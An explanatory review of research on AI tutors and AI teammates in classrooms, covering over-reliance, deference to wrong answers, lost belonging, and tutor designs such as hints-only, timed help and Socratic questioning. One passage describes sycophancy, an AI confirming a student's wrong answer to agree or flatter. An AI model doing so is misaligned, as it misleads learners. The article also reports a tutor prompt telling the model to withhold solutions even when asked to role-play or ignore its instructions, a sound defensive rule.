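# AI tutors and AI teammates in the classroom: the risks to reasoning, engagement and belonging, and how to design against them

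## AI tutors, AI teammates and the three risks

An AI tutor is a conversational AI system that helps one student at a time learn, through hints, questions, explanations or feedback. An AI teammate, which some researchers call an AI peer, is an AI agent that joins a student group's discussion as a member. Both now usually run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Much of the tutoring happens on general-purpose chatbots that no teacher chose. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites figures that people of college age send nearly half of all messages to ChatGPT, and that more than a quarter of their messages relate to learning. Researchers have raised three main worries about these systems: that students will reason less for themselves, accept wrong answers, and lose their ties to one another.

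One undergraduate in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had up to 35 minutes to learn about CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and write an essay on it. The student asked ChatGPT for the main technical challenges, got a list of four with short explanations, asked which to address first, and then asked for promising ways around it. The chatbot was acting as a tutor because it explained the topic and the student still had to write the essay.

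Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish a tutoring system, which reacts to what a learner does, from a teammate, which starts exchanges itself and keeps one role from week to week. In *Out of sync*, they placed an AI teammate named Alex Ivy in 17 undergraduate teams, which met in a text chat for about ten minutes a week. One version of Alex Ivy asked a what-if question when a team agreed too quickly, and another invited members who had gone quiet to contribute. A separate part of the software monitored the chat for such moments and triggered these messages without any student requesting them. The platform limited Alex Ivy to roughly 30 percent of the turns.

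Tutoring software is much older than language models. Early "intelligent tutoring systems" followed rules and used models of the learner that experts designed by hand, as *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) recounts. Specialists worked out the steps of a problem in advance, and the software compared a student's entry with those steps. It could give precise hints, but only on problems its designers had prepared. The review *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) reports that a language model can write hints without sample solutions or records of past students, and that with careful engineering these hints can compete with those people write. But they can also contain errors that prepared hints would not. In one study the review covers, hints for beginning programmers sometimes contained misleading information. In another, on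 logic proofs, the hints were 75 percent accurate.

The older software also could not do students' homework for them. A different student in Contractor and Reyes's experiment pasted in the essay assignment, received a complete essay, edited it lightly and came back to ask for the word count.

### Assisted and unaided performance

Suppose Mara and Jonas practise the same 20 algebra problems. Mara uses an AI tutor and gets 18 right. Jonas works alone, makes several false starts and gets 12 right. On Friday, both take a closed-book quiz on similar problems, and Mara gets 9 right while Jonas gets 13. Mara's 18 is her assisted performance, which is how well she does while the AI is available. Her 9 is her unaided performance, and only that score measures what she learned. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would wrongly conclude that Mara had learned more.

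If Mara had tried each problem first and asked the tutor to explain her errors, she might have scored 15 on Friday. The teacher could not have told from her practice score which kind of help she had used.

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that practice scores can mislead. Bjork (1999) describes training conditions that bring rapid improvement during practice but poor retention afterwards, and others that slow learners down but help them retain more. Learners can therefore overestimate how much they have learned. Bjork and Yan (2014) discuss several conditions of the second kind, which Bjork named "desirable difficulties": spreading practice over time, mixing different kinds of problem, and testing oneself instead of rereading. Each makes the learner process the material with more effort. For example, recalling a half-forgotten rule strengthens a student's memory of it. If a tutor supplies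 the rule, the student loses that benefit.

Slower work is not always better, though. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned 211 undergraduates either to have access to GPT-4o or to use no AI, and gave everyone the same amount of time. Students with access spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later gain falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, more in the AI group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the first gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. Whether AI help does harm depends on which effort it removes and how the student uses the time saved.

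### Effect sizes

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. In Contractor and Reyes's comparison group, the SD on the first test was about 26 percentage points, so the 7.2-point gain equals 0.28 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves an average student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile, while a gain of 0.1 SD moves the student to about the 54th.

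Contractor and Reyes compare their result with two benchmarks from earlier research, a median effect of 0.10 SD in 747 randomized trials of educational programmes and an effect of 0.29 SD for structured tutoring by people. The comparison somewhat favours their own result, because the 747 trials used standardized tests, whereas theirs asked five questions on a topic that students had just spent half an hour studying. They also pooled 14 other student trials that compared AI with no AI on unaided tests, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

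That average covers very different results. In a Turkish high-school trial, unrestricted GPT-4 lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD, while in a small engineering trial, students who used AI with a structured set of prompts gained 0.86 SD. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports a learning effect of 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47 that includes real harm. Results differed greatly between studies, perhaps partly because some let students use AI during the test and so measured assisted performance.

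Results also depend on how recent the AI model is. A 2023 programming trial in the pool of 14 used OpenAI's Codex, a trial with dental students used ChatGPT-3.5, and the Turkish trial used GPT-4. Alex Ivy, in an October 2026 paper, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so a result means little without the model's name and the date. Better models can shift results in either direction. They make fewer errors for students to absorb, but in Contractor and Reyes's theoretical model, a student hands an essay over to the AI when its version is good enough compared with the student's own, and that condition becomes easier to meet with every release.

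### Help that replaces effort

The worry about reasoning is that students who hand part of their thinking to an AI practise it less and so retain less knowledge, and that their unaided performance falls while their assisted performance stays high. Over-reliance means using AI help where the student's own effort would have produced more learning.

Three observations together would support this chain: students with AI do less of the work themselves, they score lower without the AI than similar students who never had it, and the loss falls mainly on those who handed over the work. A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises, comes close to showing all three. It uses 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimates that homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students adopted AI.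 Contractor and Reyes, citing the same paper, add that the exam losses were concentrated among the students who finished homework fastest. AI users who took as long as non-users scored the same. Students chose whether to adopt AI, so the estimates are weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give.

Contractor and Reyes found a similar split. Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted essays rated 1.50 SD above the comparison group's, but when they wrote alone a week later, they scored 0.14 SD below it. These students made up only 9 percent of AI users, a handful of people. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults solved board-game puzzles with GPT-5.5 and then played similar puzzles alone. Those who asked directly for the solution tended to play worse alone (a correlation of −0.22), and those who thought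 aloud tended to play better (+0.36). People chose how to talk to the assistant, so part of the link may exist because stronger players find it easier to put their thoughts into words.

Becoming worse at reasoning is a greater harm than learning less of one topic. To show that AI causes it, a study would have to find a deficit on tasks that students never did with AI, or one that lasts after they go back to working alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues that hint at this harm. After AI help with mathematics and reading, people gave up sooner on later tasks without it. The tests came straight afterwards, so they do not show how long the effect lasts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an observational study of colonoscopy that suggests doctors lost some of a skill they already had. Unaided doctors found precancerous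 growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards, though other changes over the same period could explain part of that drop.

### Fluent answers that invite deference

Deference means accepting what the AI says without checking it, even when it is wrong. A language model writes wrong explanations as fluently as right ones. Learners lack the knowledge to spot the mistake, so it can end up in their homework and perhaps their memory. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy, can also lead the AI to confirm a student's wrong answer.

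To establish this, a researcher would plant errors in the AI's answers and compare students who see them with students who have no AI. If the first group does worse, the AI has led them into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. To show that fluency is the cause, a further test would need to find that the same wrong answer convinces fewer people when it is awkwardly phrased or marked as uncertain.

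Students may defer to AI for reasons other than trusting it too much. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more because it was available at 2 a.m. and nobody would judge them for asking. One said, "I know AI hallucinates and makes mistakes," but admitted to using it more than was wise. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a survey question about trust is a poor way to detect deference, and that warnings about errors may not change students' habits.

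### An AI that takes the place of other people

The same interviews are also relevant to the worry about belonging. Students now ask the AI questions they once asked a classmate or a teaching assistant. They talk to each other less, and because those conversations were how they got to know one another, they come to feel less a part of the class. HEPI's *Is AI quietly eroding the social core of student teamwork?* reports that students use AI to summarise a group member's contribution, or to clarify a part they did not understand, when they might have asked the person who wrote it. In a group with an AI teammate, the AI also takes up some of the talking time, and Nixon and colleagues note that earlier single-session work found weaker belonging.

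If AI weakens belonging by replacing contact between people, that contact should fall after the AI arrives. Belonging should also fall further than in similar classes without the AI, and most among the students who lost the most contact. A single survey could not establish this, because lonely students may turn to AI more, which would produce the same pattern. Some questions students now ask an AI would otherwise have gone unasked, so they don't replace human contact.

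### Belonging, safety and acceptance

Sense of belonging is a student's feeling of being an accepted and valued member of a group, class or institution. *A Question of Belonging* (Walton and Cohen, 2007) reports the classic experiments on how it affects study. In one, Black and White undergraduates had to name either two friends who would fit in well in the computer science department, which is easy, or eight, which is hard. The number did not affect White students' ratings of their own potential in the subject. Black students who had struggled to name eight rated their potential far below average, and only 30 percent of them encouraged a Black first-year student to pursue computer science, against 77 percent of the other Black participants. Walton and Cohen call the underlying state "belonging uncertainty", in which students who already wonder whether people like them belong take a small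 sign of isolation as evidence that they do not.

Their second experiment tested a way to remove the doubt. In a one-hour session, first-year students read that most students worry about belonging at first and that the worry fades. Over the following week, Black students in this group reported studying 4 hours 35 minutes a day, against 3 hours 13 minutes in a control group, and sent professors about three times as many e-mails with questions. Their grades also later improved relative to the control group's. White students did not gain, and on some measures did worse. Only 37 students took part, 18 of them Black.

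In a larger study, *A Brief Social-Belonging Intervention Improves Academic and Health Outcomes of Minority Students*, Walton and Cohen (2011) followed 92 students for three years and found that a similar session halved the grade gap between Black and White students. Walton, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Where and with whom does a brief social-belonging intervention promote progress*, then tested a short online version with 26,911 students at 22 institutions. It helped more students complete their first year full-time, but only where the college gave students' groups real opportunities to belong. If an AI removes some of the everyday contact that offers these opportunities, reassurance is therefore unlikely to repair the loss. Students who felt more secure also wrote to their professors more, so a loss of belonging could further reduce help-seeking.

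Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that its members can speak up without being embarrassed or punished. Amy Edmondson's 1999 study is the usual reference. Psychological safety differs from belonging, which is one person's feeling, and it grows as group members see contributions welcomed.

*Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) adapts a model of how receptive teams are to human newcomers and applies it to AI teammates. It defines an AI teammate as one that acts autonomously and shares a goal with human partners, each depending on the other to reach it. Receptivity has three parts. Reflection is the team changing its routines and roles to fit the newcomer in. Knowledge utilization is the team recognising and using what the newcomer knows. Psychological acceptance is how far people regard the newcomer, here an AI, as a real member of their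 team. The researchers measured acceptance by asking whether people enjoyed working with the AI, had confidence in its ability and found it instrumental in reaching the team's goals.

Harris-Watson and colleagues tested the model twice. First, 536 adults watched a video of one of eight AI agents, some of them film robots, and imagined it joining a team they knew. Then 185 people worked in small teams over Zoom with an AI called Vero, whose lines a hidden person delivered, mostly from a script. In the Zoom teams, acceptance depended much more on how competent Vero seemed than on how warm it seemed (regression coefficients of 0.58 and 0.17). Of the model's three parts, only acceptance predicted whether people wanted to keep working as a team. All the answers came from one survey at the end of a three-hour session, so the researchers could not tell which attitude came first. The survey also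 did not ask whether the human members felt that they belonged, and a group can accept an AI while one of its students feels left out.

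## Choosing how much help the tutor gives

A teacher or developer who sets up an AI tutor must first decide how readily it should help. It can answer whatever a student asks, give hints but withhold solutions, or stay locked until the student has worked alone for a while. It can also offer help only at moments the software selects, with no way for the student to request it. A student learns little from spending twenty minutes stuck on one line of algebra, or from being given that line. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) recounts that researchers were discussing this "assistance dilemma" long before chatbots.

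### Answers on request or hints only

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor that gave open answers with one that gave hints. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school, in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's curriculum. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem. Practice and exam scores both counted towards grades.

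The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's. The rest had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had guardrails, meaning instructions or software limits that stop a tutor from simply giving answers. Both tutors ran on GPT-4.

Practice scores rose by 48 percent with GPT Base and by 127 percent with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base classes scored 17 percent below the classes that never had AI, a loss of about 0.19 SD. The GPT Tutor classes scored almost exactly the same as the classes without AI, and the uncertainty in that estimate allows for a gain of at most about 0.08 SD. The guardrails therefore removed the harm but did not produce a detectable gain on the exam.

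The two tutors differed only in their prompts, the hidden text that GPT-4 received before the student's first message. The GPT Base prompt contained the problem, a request to tutor the student through it, and an instruction to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got it. The researchers wrote a prompt of about a page for GPT Tutor. They told the model to ask what the student had done and where they were stuck, and to give no help until the student replied. It was then to reveal as little as possible at first, and more if the student still struggled. It was never to give the full solution, even if the student asked it to play a role or ignore its instructions. If a student produced a correct answer without any guidance, the model was to confirm it and ask for an explanation.

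Teachers at the school supplied the rest of the prompt: a worked solution to each practice problem, the mistakes students were likely to make, and a reply to each mistake. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Some students read the slope as 2, because 2 stands in front of the x. The prompt listed this mistake and told the model to warn the student that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope directly. Preparing this material for all 57 practice problems across the three grades took the teachers real work.

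GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, because it withheld answers and also had the correct ones. The trial cannot fully separate these effects, but Bastani and colleagues found good evidence that most of the harm came from copying. They asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem. It was right only 51 percent of the time, and most of its errors were in the reasoning. If those errors had misled students, students should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems, but they did not. During practice, arithmetic errors hurt students' performance about as much as reasoning errors did. High-school students can catch arithmetic errors if they read the working, so they were apparently not reading it. Their messages also fit this explanation, since GPT Base users most often just asked for the answer, while GPT Tutor users came to ask for help with a step or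 offer their own attempts. GPT Tutor users also spent 13 percent more time with the tutor. A current model would get far fewer of these problems wrong, but students could copy from it just as easily.

Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not.

The trial has limits that matter to anyone copying its design. It took place in one school, and the exam came minutes after the practice, so it does not measure what students remembered a month later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" and that a better tutor might produce gains (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). A teacher and a staff member also supervised the classrooms and made sure that nobody opened another website.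 At home, a student who tires of hints can put the same question to an ordinary chatbot, and the trial did not measure how many would.

### Help on demand or help that the system times

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Stefanos Poulidis later examined whether learners should decide when they get help. Their 12-week study used chess, where software can evaluate every move. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Each received 10 dollars and could earn up to 150 more in bonuses.

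The players trained against a chess engine set to their own level, alongside their usual coaching. The study's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, shows that the app alerted every player at critical positions that a best move existed, without revealing it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the missed move and explained it. The researchers randomly gave half of the players a button that revealed the best move at any time.

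Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with alerts alone improved by 64 percent over the 12 weeks, while players who also had the button improved by 30 percent. Knowledge at Wharton reports that tests weeks after the programme ended still showed this gap. During training games, though, the players with the button did better until the others caught up. Both groups learned more than club players who took no part, but people who join a training programme may differ from those who don't.

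The players who had the button struggled to limit their use of it. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game, or once every three or four moves, in the last. They knew they should use it less, and one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." They played 24 percent fewer training games than the others, and many said that pressing the button took away their sense of achievement. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, the largest group, 40 percent, chose training with no tips.

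Strong players over-relied on help as much as weak ones. More motivated players, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, lost much less, but even they learned less with the button than without it. Asking for help with easy positions, or with positions far beyond a player's ability, did little harm. The harm came from asking about positions that were difficult but within reach, which are the ones a player learns most from working out.

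Poulidis and the Bastanis interpret this as a failure of self-regulation, and the rising number of requests supports them. But the button gave players both control over when they got help and complete solutions. A button that gave hints might have done much less harm, though the study didn't test one. Part of the gap must also come from playing fewer games. The result is strong evidence against a solution button and weaker evidence against letting learners ask for help.

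Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds before a hint, or limiting the number of requests in a session. The chess study tested neither. Timing help is also easier in chess than in most school subjects, because an engine knows the best move and can estimate how hard it is to find. In the school physics system in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), the student and the software share the decision. The student names a topic or problem they are struggling with. If it is a single problem, the software gives hints for it. If several related questions come up, the software treats these as a sign of a gap in the basics and adds explanations and further exercises.

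### A period of independent work

Before running the experiment in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) registered the prediction that students would learn more if they had to read first and ask the tutor later. In February 2025 they brought 334 university students into a laboratory in Berlin. After a baseline test, the students had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, which drew its answers from the course material. A third read alone for ten minutes and then had the tutor for the remaining 15. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

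Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who had it from the start gained 0.34 SD. Those who had to read first gained 0.13 SD, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The 0.21 SD difference between the two tutor groups just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066), so the evidence that making students read first did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

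The students with open access needed little restraining. They read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question and asked more as they went on. The students who had to wait asked more questions per minute, starting with a burst as soon as the tutor opened and then tailing off. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students had stored up points of confusion that they could have cleared up as they read. The ten-minute delay was not extreme, since students who had no tutor guessed that about 17 minutes of reading would be best. The students who had to wait enjoyed preparing for the test more than students without a tutor did, and were somewhat overconfident about their results.

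The benefits went mainly to students who had scored below average on the baseline test, and to those who said they rarely put off important work. Students who cared little about being bored or entertained gained 0.50 SD, while those who cared more gained nothing. These comparisons use small subgroups, and Fischer and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

The experiment also made studying without a tutor harder than usual, because nobody could take notes or mark the text. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this matters. In that trial, 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools studied two short history passages and were tested three days later. The analysis included 344 of them. Some used a chatbot for one passage and took notes on the other. The rest used the chatbot alone for one passage and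 the chatbot plus notes for the other. Pupils understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used the chatbot alone. Most still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped more.

Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read, so their result does not show that the chatbot did harm. It shows that note-taking is harder for a chatbot to beat than silent reading. The gain in Berlin might well have been smaller if the comparison group had been allowed to take notes. The English trial used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model when the trial ran in 2024.

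### Unrestricted use over several years

Laboratory sessions and supervised classrooms cannot show what happens when teenagers choose their own chatbot and use it at home. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) comes closer, using the Chinese school data mentioned in the introduction. In June 2025, the researchers asked students in one county in central China when they had first used generative AI. About 80 percent had adopted it. The researchers compared how these students' marks changed after the month they started with the marks of students who never adopted it.

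Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. In mathematics the loss was 22 percent, close to the 17 percent in the Turkish trial. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly because these exams cover several years of material. Among students who had used AI for two years or more, scores were 24 percent lower on the high school exam and 18 percent lower on the college exam.

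The more students used AI, the lower their exam scores. Those who reported up to an hour a week scored 5 percent lower, and those who reported five hours or more scored 30 percent lower. The loss was 24 percent for lower-secondary students and 17 percent for older ones. It was also 24 percent for the third of students with the best marks before AI, compared with 16 percent for the weakest third. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in mid-2025, perhaps because students and teachers were adapting.

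Losses this large are hard to explain through homework alone. Students saved two to three hours a week, about 5 or 6 percent of their study time, but their exam marks fell by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues argue that practice is worth more than other study time, and that students who hand over their weekend homework to AI probably hand over other work too. Adopters' and non-adopters' marks moved together until adoption, and a fall as large as 20 percent in six months was extremely rare among students who did not use AI. This makes it less likely that the losses came from something else going wrong in students' lives just as they took up AI. The adoption dates are less certain, because they come from students' memories.

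### Why the results conflict

The table sets these studies beside the essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes.

| Study | Learners and length | Help from the AI | Work the AI could do for them | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Grades 9–11, four 90-minute sessions | Answers on request | Graded problems | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same | Hints only | Little | No difference |
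| INSEAD Knowledge (chess) | Club players, 12 weeks | Alerts and a best-move button | Choosing moves | +30%, against +64% with alerts only |
| Fischer and colleagues | University students, 25 minutes | Questions at any time | None | +0.34 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues | Same | Questions after 10 minutes | None | +0.13 SD, not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, up to 35 minutes | Any question | An essay | +0.27 SD |
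| Strömberg and colleagues | Grades 7–12, up to 30 months | Any question | Graded homework | −20% |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Ages 14–15, 10–15 minutes | Questions on a text | None | Below note-taking |

Age may explain only part of the pattern. The clear losses are among school pupils and the clear gains among university students, and younger pupils in China lost more than older ones. But teachers there told the researchers that older pupils had more supervised work and stricter rules about AI, so supervision may account for some of the difference. The chess players, many of them adults, also did worse with the button.

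Whether the assisted work itself earns a reward seems to matter more than the stakes of the final test, which explain little. The Chinese entrance exams decide which high school or college a student can attend, and scores on them fell anyway. Practice problems in Turkey and homework in China both carried marks, so students gained immediately from copying answers. In Berlin, only the final test earned a reward. Students had nothing to hand in before it, so they could use the tutor to understand the text or to waste time, but not to complete an assignment.

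Contractor and Reyes's experiment doesn't easily fit this explanation, because their students had an essay to hand in and still gained on average. However, few of them had the chatbot write it, and those few did no better a week later than students without AI. Everyone also had the same amount of time, so students were less tempted to finish early, whereas a Chinese student who outsourced an assignment saved about 20 minutes of the weekend.

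Some trials may have found no harm because they were too short. The chess players showed restraint at first but lost it over 12 weeks, and in China the loss was small in the first month and took six months to reach its full size. A 25-minute session ends before changes like these could begin, and it also tests memory too early. *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which students who used AI to study new material tended to remember less of it weeks later, so the gain in Berlin might not have lasted. Length does not explain why other trials did find harm, since the Turkish students did worse within a single session.

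Fischer and colleagues directly manipulated only one factor, whether students had to read first, and requiring it did not help. Their delay was based on time, whereas GPT Tutor in Turkey required students to show some work before it gave any help. A student may have nothing to show after ten minutes with a textbook, but a wrong first attempt at a problem gives the tutor something to respond to.

The best explanation, then, is that unrestricted AI does harm when its output can replace the exercise students learn from and students have a reason to let it. Nobody has tested this by giving the same students the same tutor with and without marked work to hand in. A review of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant differences by type of task, discipline or length of the programme. The review therefore doesn't support the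 explanation, although its main division was between solving problems and acquiring knowledge, which is not quite the same as whether the AI could complete the work.

### Which setting for which students

For marked problems in school, the evidence favours a tutor that has the correct solution, waits for the student to attempt the problem, and then gives only hints. Schools can expect this design to avoid a loss in learning, but it may not produce a gain. Larger benefits may be possible with more careful design. Strömberg and colleagues cite a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with a purpose-built AI tutor than in an active-learning class. Strömberg and colleagues also note that Harvard students are unusually motivated.

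University students who are reading for a test can have the tutor open from the start. Locking it for the first ten minutes did not help them, and asking them to take their own notes as they read is probably a better safeguard. Where students practise one skill for months and the software can recognise a good answer, alerts at important moments seem better than a button that reveals solutions. Chess is the only subject in which anyone has compared the two over months, so applying the result to programming or algebra is no more than a reasonable guess.

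High marks are a poor reason to let the tutor give more help. The strongest pupils lost the most in the study in China, and skill did not protect the players in the chess study. In Berlin, even open access did not help students who procrastinate or are easily distracted. Such students may need someone to check on them more than they need a different setting.

Coaching students to ask better questions might add something to a well-chosen setting, but there is no good evidence yet that it can replace one and let the tutor stay open. The chess players already understood the risk and still pressed the button. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested software that coaches people to ask for targeted help while they solve problems. Its users improved by 1.9 points on a knowledge test, against 1.2 in the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.174). Their ratings of how well they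 managed their own learning also improved no more than the comparison group's.

The settings on a school's tutor don't control the chatbot on a student's phone. For homework, a teacher may do more by moving marks to work done in class than by changing the tutor's settings, because that removes the reward for copying. This is an inference from comparing the trials, none of which tested it.

### Signs that a setting is failing

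The students' first messages are the easiest place to look. Research on help-seeking, which Li and colleagues review, separates instrumental requests, in which students ask for just enough to continue, from executive requests, in which they want the problem or the next step done for them. Students who make executive requests tend to learn less. Bastani and colleagues applied a simple version of this distinction to their logs, counting a conversation as superficial if the student at any point merely repeated the question or asked for the answer. Almost all conversations with GPT Base were superficial. With GPT Tutor, a much larger share were not, and students sent more messages per problem as the sessions went on. If students keep pasting the question into a hints-only tutor, it is not working as intended.

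Trends over weeks matter more than any one session. The chess players' requests per game more than doubled, which an average over the whole programme would have hidden. The same players also played fewer games, so it helps to count how much students practise. If a tutor has a waiting period, a rush of long questions when it ends suggests that students needed help earlier.

Very short completion times are another warning sign. In the Chinese data, students without AI almost never finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81 percent of students who had used AI for more than five months did. A teacher can set a similar threshold from assignments that students completed before the tutor was introduced, or under supervision. Very short times combined with very good marks are more worrying than either alone. Among the AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores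 did worst in exams.

A short closed-book quiz every few weeks, on the same material as the practice, shows whether students are learning. If practice scores rise while quiz scores stay flat or fall, the tutor is giving too much help. The logs give only indirect evidence of this, and students' opinions will not reveal it. The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less, and the English pupils preferred the method that taught them less.

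## Making the tutor draw out the student's own reasoning

The hints-only tutor in the Turkish trial stopped students from copying, yet they learned no more than classmates who had a textbook and notes. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider research, where tutors designed not to give answers away have not consistently beaten learning without AI. A student who cannot get the answer from a tutor can still guess, type one word, or wait for the next hint to narrow the choices.

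Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, trace part of the problem to how developers usually build these tutors, as chat windows beside the exercise that respond only when a student writes to them. Students can ask for help before trying anything, and those who make a mistake get no help unless they ask. Students who use educational software often abandon an assignment after a mistake, so a tutor that responds only when asked may never help them.

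### From a wrong answer back to the problem

Developers can instead build the tutor into the exercise. The student has to submit an attempt before any help appears. If the attempt is wrong, the tutor starts a conversation by asking a smaller question that the student can probably answer. It uses the reply to choose the next question, then sends the student back to the original problem to write out the full answer. Teaching through guiding questions is called Socratic tutoring.

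Within one problem, the tutor usually asks a broad question, then a narrower one, and finally gives the answer if the student is still stuck. From one problem to the next, the tutor should give less help, so that the student ends up working alone. Teachers call this fading.

University teachers already build tutors like this. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports 19 classes with a Socratic coach. One coach gave a short quiz before class and required students to explain their answers before moving on. Another helped with Python programming by explaining the logic and errors, without writing any code that counted towards a grade. The trial also included course guides and practice-exam generators, so its overall gain does not show how much the questioning contributed.

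### One fence problem, two tutors

Asher and colleagues had adults practise turning descriptions of fences into equations. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y. One side of length x has a 10-foot gate opening. The perimeter is 2x + 2y feet and the opening needs no fencing, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

One participant wrote x + 2y = 500. That would be right for a yard with one side open, such as a yard along a river. Here it leaves out a whole side, when only 10 feet need no fencing. If x is 100 feet, the equation makes y 200 feet, and a yard that size needs 590 feet of fencing, 90 more than the daycare has.

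A tutor that explains might reply that the equation leaves out an entire side, although the gate takes up only 10 feet of it, and then give the correct equation. The student reads the accurate explanation and goes on to the next problem without writing anything. Nobody else knows whether the student could now set up the equation, and the student may not know either.

The tutor in the experiment asked questions instead. It first asked how much fencing a rectangle with no gate would need, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y = 500, which showed that they knew how to add up the sides of a rectangle. The tutor then asked how a 10-foot gate changes the total. The participant answered that the side was no longer needed, removed one x, and went back to x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked whether the gate takes up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and how to write the length of that side. The participant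 replied, "Oh, it'd be 2x+2y-10=500."

The participant wrote three times after the first mistake, explained the faulty reasoning, and produced the final equation. The wrong equation alone could have come from forgetting a side, copying the pattern of a river problem, or believing that a gate replaces a side. A tutor that explains has to guess which, but this one asked and found out from the participant's second reply. Its last question gave away much of the answer, though, because it mentioned subtracting the 10 feet, so only a new problem could show whether the participant had understood gates. The test afterwards included one about a farm with a 12-foot gate on one side and an 8-foot gate on another, for which the answer is 2x + 2y − 20 = 500.

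### Asking compared with explaining

Asher and colleagues recruited adults in the United States online. The 400 participants had all first failed to write the equation for a fence along a river; the researchers paid and dismissed another 470 people who got it right. The 400 participants then worked through three practice problems about a gate, a yard with internal fences, and a pen whose sides cost different amounts.

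After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a prepared explanation and a diagram. A third got the same material and, after a mistake, two or three sentences from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about their own error. The fourth group chatted with a Socratic tutor running on the same model. Its prompt included the correct equation and instructions to ask guiding questions and keep each reply to a few sentences. Ordinary software, not the language model, checked every equation. After six replies without a correct equation, the tutor gave the answer and explained it.

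Everyone then took a five-question test with no help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one was another fence with a missing side, and one combined several features. Asher and colleagues had registered a prediction that the Socratic tutor would take much longer, feel more demanding to learners, and teach no more than the explanations. They were right about the time but wrong about the other two points.

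| Feedback after each attempt | Harder versions of practised problems | Missing-side problem | Combined problem | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Personalized explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

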